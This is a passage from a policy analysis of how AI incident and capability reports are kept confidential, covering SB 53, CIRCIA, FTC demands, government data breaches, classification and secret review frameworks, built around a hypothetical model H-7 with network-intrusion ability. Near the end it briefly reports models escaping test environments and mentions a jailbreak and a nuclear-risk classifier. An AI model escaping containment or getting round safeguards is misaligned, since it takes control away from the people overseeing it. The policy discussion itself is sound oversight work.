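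By contrast, a federal employee who breaks the Trade Secrets Act by disclosing a company's secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Besides trade secrets, the Act covers a company's processes, operations, style of work, income and losses. An official who gave Halden's training method to a friend at a rival company would clearly break it, and one who leaked the planned release date might too.

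But the Act does not cover officials at Cal OES, members of Congress acting as legislators, or a testing firm working for Halden. It also has an exception for lawful disclosure, which generally covers a court order or an official committee request. Prosecutors rarely use the Act. It mainly affects cautious civil servants deciding whether to release something, who face personal risk only if they release too much.

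### Laws that keep reports out of lawsuits

Congress has sometimes protected reports much more strongly than SB 53 does. Once its implementing rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Nobody may obtain one through discovery or use it as evidence in any federal, state or local proceeding. This protection also covers drafts and other records created solely to prepare the report, but records created for any other purpose remain open to discovery. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors and regulators.

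An older program, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, covers information that companies volunteer under the 2002 law on critical infrastructure. If a company submits information in good faith and marks it correctly, neither the government nor a private party may use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials may still use it to prosecute crimes or show it to Congress. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

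| Law | Records request | Civil lawsuit | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Exempt | No protection of its own | No limit on use |
| California's AI cyber playbook law | Confidential | Official information privilege, probably in its absolute form | Only approved state staff may see it |
| 2015 cyber information sharing law | Exempt | Sharing does not waive a privilege | No use in regulatory enforcement |
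| 2002 critical infrastructure law | Exempt | No direct use without the company's consent | No direct use in civil cases |
| CIRCIA | Exempt | No discovery and no use as evidence | No enforcement based solely on the report |

One objection to such a bar is that it can shield negligence. Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a 1996 crash at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already applied for federal safety money to improve the intersection, and the application had required it to gather accident data. Guillen wanted those records, but a federal law kept data that a local government had collected for the funding program out of discovery and evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003).

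The usual reply is in the same decision, where the Court read the bar narrowly. Accident reports that the sheriff had collected for police work were not protected in the sheriff's hands, even if the county's engineers had copies in a protected file. Guillen could still learn what had happened at the intersection, but he couldn't use the county's compilation to show how much the county had known.

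The reply is weaker for AI incidents because there is no sheriff, and the developer's logs may be the only record of what H-7 did. The state laws don't require developers to keep those logs. If Halden deleted them after 90 days and only a protected report survived, the daughter would have a right to the underlying facts but no way to find them. A company could also try to protect its investigation by labeling it as preparation for the report. CIRCIA's "sole purpose" test guards against that, but a judge would have to examine each document's purpose.

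Still, a lawyer who knows that a jury may hear the report will advise Halden to write as little as SB 53 allows and never amend it. If California barred lawyers from using incident reports and amendments in lawsuits, and also required developers to preserve the logs, officials would probably get better reports and victims would lose little. Federal judges follow federal privilege law when deciding federal claims, so only Congress could extend the bar to those claims.

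### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency confirmed it is looking for possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it began that summer.

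Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson who gave no details, people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Testimony may matter more than the paperwork, because executives under oath have to answer questions on the spot, without the weeks lawyers can spend polishing a written report.

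Requests on that scale could easily cover a developer's copies of its Cal OES filings, and SB 53 would give the company no grounds to refuse. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation extends to METR, an outside evaluator that has read unredacted versions of some of Anthropic's risk reports. A non-disclosure agreement doesn't override a lawful demand, so investigators can also seek a report from any evaluator who keeps a copy.

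Once the FTC has the documents, federal law protects them fairly well. Material that companies supply under compulsion in a law enforcement investigation is exempt from FOIA, and the agency may not publish trade secrets. Staff can share the material with other law enforcement agencies, including state attorneys general, if those agencies promise to keep it confidential. The FTC can also give it to congressional committees, but must tell the company about the request. After the investigation, the company can ask for its documents back. A company can lose secrecy by petitioning the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand, because the petition normally goes on the public record.

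The FTC's confidentiality protections do not bar the use of documents as evidence, as CIRCIA's do, because the FTC gathers documents to decide whether to sue. The company can ask for a protective order before its documents appear in court, but a complaint may still describe their contents, as California's complaint did with what OpenAI had told the state.

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body. In early October the Force announced that AI companies must give immediate notice of incidents and fix them, as Curi reported. If Ferguson's FTC staff can read those notices, developers will be reporting their failures to an agency that may sue over them. Information shared under the 2015 cyber law has some protection because regulators may not use it for enforcement, but ordinary incident notices don't have that protection.

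### Three government breaches

| | What the system held | How long intruders had access | What they are known to have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Security Assessment Tool, January 2024 | Companies' chemical holdings, weaknesses and security plans, and personal data for terrorism checks | Up to three days | Nothing, according to CISA |
| Federal courts' filing system, public in August 2025 | Court records, including sealed ones | Years | Sealed documents, but there is no public list |
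| Homeland Security staff records, October 2026 | Names, contact details and assignments | Unknown | Records on more than 41,000 people, now published |

Of the three, the chemical security tool most resembles a library of capability reports. Companies had to describe their own weak points in it so that the government could check their defenses. Its files dated from June 2007 to July 2023, when the program's legal authority lapsed. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Site Security Plan (SSP) Revisions* explains that the agency can no longer require facilities to submit anything. Six months after the lapse, the old filings were still on a system that an attacker could reach over the internet.

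An attacker broke into an Ivanti remote access device at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on January 23, 2024, installed a program for running commands, and used it several times over two days. CISA found the activity on January 26 and took the system offline (CISA, 2024). In a letter to companies, it reported no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys where that kind of access could not reach them. This is probably the best evidence that a government office can keep companies' secrets safe after an intruder gets in, though it comes from the agency that was breached.

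CISA sent the letter on June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. It had never collected addresses for the individuals whose data it held for terrorism checks, so it had to ask the companies to tell them.

Hackers have stolen sealed files from US federal courts. Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) cites a report that the intruders used stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server, and searched specifically for sealed records. Two people familiar with the matter said that the hackers worked for the Russian state. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) reports that the targets included espionage, fraud and money laundering cases in at least three federal circuits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* dates breaches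 of the courts' system back to at least 2020 and finds that officials have given little clear information about what the hackers took.

In *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), U.S. Courts acknowledged only "escalated cyberattacks" on the judiciary's case system. The judiciary had not begun adding multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, until that May. Several courts went back to paper for sealed documents. In September new guidance let some of them accept electronic filings again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*. In 2026 the courts raised their fees for online records to help pay for an upgrade that could cost $800 million, according to Law360's *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades*.

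If Halden moved the daughter's lawsuit to federal court, as defendants from other states often can, and the judge sealed the report, it would go into the part of the system that the hackers had searched. Attacks on court contractors are a further risk. In October 2026 a cyberattack on BAE Systems shut down the service it runs to send out notices for every federal bankruptcy court. Greig (2026), in *Federal bankruptcy courts dealing with outages after contractor cyberattack*, could not get officials to say whether anyone had stolen data.

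In protest against the government's immigration raids, a group calling itself the Department of Peace gave the Homeland Security records to the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets, which published them on October 28, 2026. *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (Washington Post, 2026) reported that current and former officials had confirmed the records were genuine, and that the records exposed undercover investigators. Some officers the newspaper reached through the leaked contact details had not yet heard about the leak.

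The group said it got in through the department's single sign-on service, which Okta provides. Okta said it had no evidence of a compromise of its own systems (Starks, 2026, *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*). Both statements could be true if the hackers logged in with compromised staff credentials, as they claim to have done (Kelly, 2026, *A severe operational failure that places the physical safety of undercover personnel*). Nobody has said publicly when they entered. The records include people who left years ago and groups set up for COVID-19 planning, so the hackers could also reach old data that the department had kept.

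The department sent a takedown notice and the social network Bluesky blocked links to the files (Constantin, 2026, *DHS leak*), but the data were already public. Reuters' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees* (2026) counted the leak as the third major government data leak to make headlines in a month, after cases at the FBI and the Defense Department.

A staff directory could help an attacker steal capability reports by showing which dozen officials handle AI incidents, and therefore whose passwords to target.

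Two of the three cases involved stolen or compromised credentials, and two of the systems were more valuable to an intruder because they kept old files online. In the chemical case, separate encryption keys seem to have kept the damage small. These cases can't show how often such systems fail, because systems that aren't breached don't make the news.

### How much to write, and how many copies to keep

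Suppose, for illustration, that each office holding Halden's report has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen. One office that keeps the report for five years has about a 10% chance of losing it. If Cal OES sends copies to five other offices, as SB 53 allows for incident reports, and all six keep them for five years, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If all six delete their copies after a year, the chance falls to about 11%, the same as for one copy kept for six years. The calculation assumes that thefts from different offices are independent, which would not hold if the offices shared a sign-on service.

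The simplest way to reduce the risk is to send fewer dangerous details. To judge H-7, an official needs to know that it crossed the threshold, how it scored, how often its safeguard fails and roughly how testers drew out its abilities. She doesn't routinely need the exact tools and settings, and she needs the log of the Corvane break-in only if she has to check Corvane's fix. A report without those details would do much less harm if it leaked, and Cal OES could forward it with less worry.

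Halden would keep the annex in any case, so a government copy would give thieves another target. But if Halden holds the only copy, it might lose, alter or delete it before a trial. The report could include a salted hash of the annex, which would expose any later change, and the law could require Halden to preserve the annex and the salt for a fixed number of years. Officials could read the annex on Halden's premises, so the government would have no copy for thieves to steal or for records requesters, litigants or congressional committees to demand.

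A government that reads the most important evidence and keeps nothing can't later show what it knew, which is a serious drawback. The official should therefore write her own short note of what she read and concluded, and the office should keep it with the report. When a flaw has a fix and no lawsuit or investigation needs the details, the office could delete the technical attachments and keep the report, the note and the hash. In 2024 the chemical security tool still held filings from 2007, and most of the companies would probably have been happy for CISA to delete them.

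## Should the most dangerous findings go through classified channels?

The breaches at the chemical security program, the federal courts and the Department of Homeland Security all hit systems built for unclassified information. The government keeps its most dangerous secrets on separate networks that only people with security clearances may use, and it could ask AI developers to send their worst findings there too. In the Halden report, the obvious candidates would be the set-up that drew out H-7's hacking ability and the log of the break-in through Corvane's software. Classified channels would protect those details better than a web portal does, but they would also keep them from most of the people who could act on them. The law also may not let officials classify something a private company worked out for itself.

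### Four ways to restrict a report

| Channel | Who may read | What a leaker risks | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-controlled portal, such as the one at Cal OES | Staff whom the office approves | Dismissal, and prosecution in limited cases, such as selling the information | A login |
| Controlled unclassified information | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | Discipline or loss of a contract, and prosecution only if another law applies | Nothing for its own files, but a set security standard for the government's |
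| Classified information | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | Loss of clearance and job, and up to ten years in prison for each offense | Cleared staff and managers, approved safes or rooms, separate computers |
| Restricted Data, the legal term for nuclear weapons secrets | People with a clearance that covers nuclear data, and a need to know | Up to ten years, or life for a leaker who means to harm the United States or help a foreign country | The same, even for information it worked out itself |

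Controlled unclassified information is the federal label for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. President Obama created the system in 2010 to replace agencies' separate labels, such as "Official Use Only". One of its categories covers security flaws in computer systems and would include the Corvane flaw. A state health official could read about the flaw without a clearance. The label doesn't exempt a document from records requests, so officials would still need a FOIA exemption to withhold it.

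A developer has to do far more to use classified channels. To hold classified information, a company needs an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. Officials then examine its ownership and foreign ties and clear its senior managers. The largest developers have cleared employees because they sell AI to the military. A smaller company like Halden might have none, and the process could easily take longer than the five weeks left before H-7's release.

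Penalties for leaks vary more than the table shows. No single law makes it a crime to disclose classified documents in general. Prosecutors mostly use the Espionage Act of 1917, which covers information "relating to the national defense", and they must prove that the leaked material fits that description. The Atomic Energy Act reserves its prison terms for people who intend, or have reason to expect, harm to the United States or a benefit to another country. An insider who knowingly tells an unauthorized person without such intent or reason faces a fine of at most $12,500 under the Act.

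### Can officials classify a company's own finding?

Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classification. An official with the power to classify must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure would cause. The information must fall into one of eight subject areas, including infrastructure weaknesses and scientific matters relating to national security. It must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to.

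Halden's discovery that H-7 can break into defended networks doesn't fit the ownership condition well. Halden owns the finding and made it without government help, so the condition could be met only through government control. The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated this finding. Officials could reply that they control the copy Halden sent them. Even if a court agreed, the classification would bind only people who learned the finding from the government, so Halden could still post its own copy online.

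The government's position is stronger when it takes part in the work. If Halden tests H-7 under a federal contract, it is producing the results for the government. If CAISI's testers find a better set-up than Halden's, the government has produced that finding itself. The government also produces any judgment about whether H-7 crosses the federal threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the June executive order, assigns that decision to the NSA's director and has officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Halden might therefore not learn how the government has assessed H-7.

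The order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An official could not lawfully classify H-7's 6% failure rate to avoid alarming hospitals, for example. But the ban depends on the official's motive, and an improper motive is hard to prove when the official can also offer a security reason.

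A 1948 plane crash shows how hard it can be to check a claim of secrecy. An American B-29 bomber went down in Georgia while its crew was testing secret electronics, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted its claim of military secrecy without reading the document. In 2000, one engineer's daughter found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and contained little about the electronics. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details of the aircraft itself might have seemed sensitive at the time. That reasoning is fair, but the widows still lost the best evidence of negligence.

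The patient's daughter in the hypothetical lawsuit against Halden could face the same obstacle. SB 53 leaves her lawyers able to obtain incident reports. But if the key facts were classified, the government could intervene to block the evidence, even though she was suing a private company.

### Private work that the government has made secret

Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception to the ownership rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data about the design or manufacture of atomic weapons are Restricted Data unless officials have declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without anyone having to classify it, and the Act makes no exception for people who worked it out themselves.

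In 1979, the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, writing that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He accepted that some of the material was already public but thought Morland's synthesis could still help a country build the bomb sooner.

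The case collapsed after six months. A researcher had found reports containing some of the same secrets on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the design in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it that September. The government dropped the suit the next day, and the article came out in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can suppress private research in this way.

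Like Morland, an AI model can combine scattered public facts into something more dangerous than any of them. Suppose H-7 correctly describes a hidden feature of a warhead in response to a tester's question. On a literal reading of the Act, Halden now has Restricted Data in its logs. Its testers may not realize this, because only people with security clearances know which answers are right.

The Act doesn't cover the findings Halden reported. Congress has passed no equivalent for hacking methods or pathogens, and it would struggle to write one. Nuclear weapon design is a narrow subject that few people outside government work on, but hundreds of thousands of people work in network security. A rule that made dangerous knowledge about network security secret from the moment it was created would make many of them offenders.

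The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work in any field, but only when the inventor applies for a patent. Defense agencies screen patent applications, and if they decide that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who breaks an order can face two years in prison. The government must renew each order every year, and the inventor can claim compensation. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, mostly on inventions that the government paid for.

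Officials have overreached here too. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented. He and his university protested publicly, and officials lifted the order within months.

Halden could avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not seeking a patent on its training method, as most developers would prefer anyway. But any law on secret AI findings could copy two features of the Act. Secrecy lapses unless an official renews it, and the owner can ask for compensation.

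### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested a commercial AI model inside a classified system. The tests began in 2024, when Anthropic placed a version of its model Claude in a Top Secret environment. There, agency staff could ask Claude questions that Anthropic's own testers could not lawfully write, and judge answers that those testers could not assess.

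After about a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about power plants, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list so that engineers without clearances could use it. Anthropic then generated artificial conversations and built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. In a preliminary test on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It did less well on real users' conversations and wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East.

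The arrangement worked because the agency kept the secrets and released only a usable extract. Halden could do the same with a finding about hacking. CAISI or the NSA would keep the full set-up, and other developers and hospitals would get a list of warning signs.

Two things limit the precedent. The agency already had the secrets, so nobody had to argue over who owned them, whereas Halden is the first to hold its findings. Anthropic also published its classifier's scores, but neither partner has said publicly how much nuclear help Claude could give before the safeguard existed.

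### What classified channels would add

Developers might include more detail in classified reports. Halden's lawyers would worry less about describing the full set-up if nobody could get the report through a records request and an official could go to prison for leaking it. The reports would also sit on networks that are much harder for outsiders to reach.

Officials could also reply through classified channels. If a developer reports an unusual attack on its model weights, an intelligence agency might tell it which foreign service was responsible and what the intruders wanted next. Halden can't find that out alone, and intelligence agencies won't tell people without security clearances if the answer would expose a source.

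Part of this benefit is available without classification. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) that the 16 existing sectors get real-time threat intelligence and help responding to incidents, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson he expected a turf war over which agency would lead.

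The threat of prison deters some leaks but not all. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, turned out to have been posting classified documents on the chat service Discord for months, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years. He could do it because millions of Americans hold clearances and his job gave him access to far more classified material than he needed. A classified library of AI findings would be safer than a portal only if officials also let few people read it.

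### People who could not read the reports

Most of the state officials who receive AI reports have no security clearance. Governors can see classified information without a background check, and federal agencies sponsor clearances for some state staff. But if Cal OES sent a classified report to the Legislature or the state's health department, it couldn't count on anyone there being allowed to read it. Classification could also weaken the duty to report, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Halden tested H-7 under a contract that kept the results secret, it could argue that it no longer had to report the same facts to California.

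Classification can keep a warning from the people at risk, as it did after the election attacks of 2016. Russian military intelligence attacked an election software vendor, apparently VR Systems, and then sent malicious emails to more than 100 local election officials. The NSA described the campaign in a top secret report in May 2017, but many state officials first heard of it that June from the news site The Intercept. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, had leaked the report to the site and was later sentenced to more than five years in prison. North Carolina, where some counties used VR Systems software, opened an investigation after the article appeared.

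Executive Order 13526 lets the head of an agency give classified information to people without security clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. But a senior official has to decide that the threat is imminent, and a flaw in hospital software may not seem imminent until a patient dies.

Foreign employees would lose access as well. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, and frontier developers employ many researchers who are not citizens. If a Canadian engineer on Halden's safety team discovered the problem, she might have to stop working on it.

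On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to an August letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. The order was an export control, not a classification decision, but a developer that had to restrict a classified finding by citizenship would face the same problem in sorting its staff.

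Classifying the findings would make it harder for outside scientists to correct mistakes. If only cleared people had seen the H5N1 papers, the biosecurity board would have lost much of the expertise that made it change its mind.

An agency that receives dangerous findings may also want to use them. The NSA defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into systems, and it told Microsoft only in early 2017, reportedly after learning that its tools had leaked. Microsoft released a fix in March, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack code in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used that code and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The hospitals were harmed because the flaw stayed classified for too long and then leaked. Halden should therefore report the Corvane flaw to Corvane before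 telling an intelligence agency.

Officials also classify too much, because they can get into trouble for releasing something but almost never for withholding it. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified. An AI office with the same habits would probably classify H-7's test score along with its set-up.

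### The uranium spill in Tennessee

On March 6, 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, where Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for Navy submarines. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid running from under a door. The leak injured nobody, but the solution could have pooled deeply enough in an elevator pit to start a nuclear chain reaction, which might have killed anyone standing nearby.

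People in Erwin didn't hear about the leak for about a year. In 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had agreed with the Navy's reactor program to mark its papers about the plant "Official Use Only" and remove them from public view. After the leak, the commission ordered the company to make changes. It put the same label on that order, so neighbors who had a legal right to ask for a hearing didn't know they had a reason to.

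The leak became public because another law requires the commission to report "abnormal occurrences" at nuclear sites to Congress every year. Its spring 2007 report included the leak, and reporters covered it. In July, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, who respectively chaired a House committee and its investigations panel, complained that the secrecy had kept both Congress and the public uninformed. The commission gave people another chance to request a hearing and began reviewing about 1,700 documents it had withheld.

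Officials hid the leak with a label for *unclassified* material, which suggests that the choice between channels matters less than how broadly officials use them. Details of naval fuel deserve protection, but the commission protected them by withholding everything about one plant, including an accident there. Officials who withheld everything about frontier models would probably hide many accidents too.

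### Secret reports and secret rules

A capability report contains facts about one company's model, while a rule tells every company how the government will treat it. Secrecy about H-7's weaknesses may protect hospitals, but secrecy about the rules for reviewing H-7 mainly stops people from checking whether officials applied them fairly. Tax law makes a similar distinction. The Internal Revenue Service keeps its formula for selecting audits secret because cheats could otherwise adjust their returns to avoid one, but the tax code and the appeals procedure are public.

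The June executive order makes a similar distinction. It classifies the tests of models' hacking ability but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, not the voluntary framework. The government later departed from this distinction when it claimed, in response to Protect Democracy's records suit, that the framework is also classified.

Critics most often object that outsiders cannot check compliance. In Rocco's *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Her group worries that unpublished criteria would make it much easier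 for officials to favor one developer over another. Allen accuses the administration of having punished AI companies that set limits on how the government could use their technology.

The other common objection concerns competition. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the framework's details. Most smaller and open-source developers were not participating. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes their fear that customers will prefer models with the government's apparent approval. The framework reportedly excludes open models, and companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same complaint about competition.

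This argument is weaker than the one about compliance. Developers with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, and the executive order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered. But a company still has to plan years ahead. Halden would want to know before training H-8 whether the government expects to hold the finished model for 30 days.

One of the government's replies is that unclassified material does not have to be public, which is true but gives no reason for withholding this material. Another is that the framework is voluntary and creates no licensing power, so it isn't really a rulebook. That is less persuasive given that the Commerce Department shut down two of Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. According to the senators' letter, the reason was an undisclosed security concern that turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak",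 a way around a model's safeguards. A voluntary framework works much like a rule when officials ask for changes to a model while threatening export controls, and the senators asked which legal powers officials rely on when they do this.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts the best argument for secrecy, that detailed hacking benchmarks could give attackers a "roadmap" for improving their own systems. Developers could also train models to pass a test they had seen in advance. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not who decides, how long a review takes, or how a company can appeal.

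Much of the framework has leaked anyway, so we can judge what the secrecy protects. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the day of the White House briefing that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit their own employees' access. In September, a second Axios report, also headed *Scoop* (2026), found that the final copy had no process for reporting incidents to the public. These details would not help anyone break into a hospital, but they let the public see that the key terms are vague and a large subject is missing, which is the purpose of publication.

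In September, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The coalition accepted in its letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. "Operational details" could include some of the test procedures, but the rest of the request would not make any capability report public.

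### What could replace publication

If the most dangerous findings have to stay secret, someone outside the agency should still be able to check how officials handle them.

Members of Congress need no clearance to see classified information, though their staff do. They can question officials in private, but they can't easily tell voters what they learn. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had a secret interpretation of a surveillance law that would shock Americans. They couldn't say what it was, and they were unable to stop the government from using it. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed this.

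Even senators' private access to information about AI seems patchy. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was one of five senators who had to ask for the government's standards by letter (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

**Inspectors general** investigate their own agencies, can read classified files, and often publish unclassified versions of their findings. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and described them in a long public report. An inspector general at the Commerce Department could examine whether CAISI had ignored a warning about H-7. The office couldn't easily examine Halden, since its job is to oversee the agency. Its independence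 also has limits. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued.

Outside auditors examine the company itself, as METR and the other embedded evaluators do now. With clearances, they could also compare what a developer told the government with what its logs show. But the government would decide who got a clearance and could revoke it, so auditors who criticized officials would risk losing theirs. The senators asked whether independent experts may take part in the government's benchmarking, and under what authority.

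**Delayed release.** Classified documents normally carry a date for declassification, often ten years ahead and in most cases no more than 25. Those periods suit secrets about spies and weapons better than secrets about software. The order on classification lets officials choose an event instead of a date, so they could classify the Corvane flaw until most hospitals had installed the fix. For H-7's set-up, a yearly renewal like the one for secret patents would force somebody to reconsider the secrecy. Delayed release doesn't help people who need to act now, but it lets historians and voters judge later whether the secrecy was honest, and officials who expect that may behave better.

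The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, and the same format would suit capability reports. The public part could give the model, the date, the type of danger, how serious officials think it is, and what the developer did about it. For H-7, that might be a paragraph reporting that the model can break into a defended network, that its safeguard failed in 6% of attempts, and that a flaw in another company's product is awaiting a fix.

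An agency writing a summary will be tempted to leave out its own failures. The Tennessee case suggests two precautions. Congress should list what a summary must contain, as it did for nuclear accidents, so that officials can't drop an entry because the subject is sensitive. An inspector general should also compare a sample of the summaries with the classified files every year and publish how many were misleading.

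## What can aggregate statistics tell the public?

SB 53 requires the state to produce yearly summaries of the incident reports and employee warnings it keeps confidential. Statisticians know how to publish figures without exposing the people they describe, but they developed most of their methods for censuses, hospitals and business surveys, where each figure covers many people or firms. California's summaries will cover only a few companies and possibly only a few incidents.

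### What the states will produce

| | Cal OES | California attorney general | New York's AI office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Covers | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed | Covered employee reports he has reviewed | Incidents it has reviewed, other information relevant to model safety, and suggested changes to the act |
| Must leave out | Anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits | The same, and anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality | The same as Cal OES |
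| Goes to | Legislature and governor | Legislature and governor | Governor, party leaders in both houses, and senior members of two technology committees |

California's rules are in the Legislature's text, and IRMI sets out New York's. All three reports must be anonymized and aggregated, but neither state defines those terms.

Neither law requires officials to publish the annual summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general publish a summary of "all critical incident and whistleblower reports", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the enacted law, the summaries go to politicians instead. The public will probably see them anyway, because the state's register of agency reports has a column for links, and the exemption that keeps the underlying filings confidential doesn't mention the summaries.

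The first California reports are due on January 1, 2027, and none had appeared by August 2026. In the California Agency Reports register, the entry for the incident report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates as far ahead as 2038 but no filing. The attorney general's entry also showed no filing, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing under 2026.

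The figures will cover only reports that the state has reviewed. Cal OES must review what developers send but may ignore what the public sends, so a hundred unread reports from hospital staff would not be counted. The state also can't count incidents that developers report only under an equivalent federal rule. The attorney general has no duty to review employee reports, and his figures will leave out warnings that employees give only to a federal agency or their own managers.

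The first incident count could easily be zero, because the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face or the similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta. Yet in November the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments. Both could be true, but a legislator who saw only the zero would be misled about how many incidents occurred that year.

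Unlike developers that redact a published document, officials don't have to disclose what they left out. Cal OES could omit an incident from its summary on national security grounds, and nothing in SB 53 requires it to say so.

### Five companies and three incidents

Every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. Most reports will therefore probably come from these larger companies, of which there are probably fewer than a dozen. From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish the names of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone trying to guess who had an incident will have a list of candidates.

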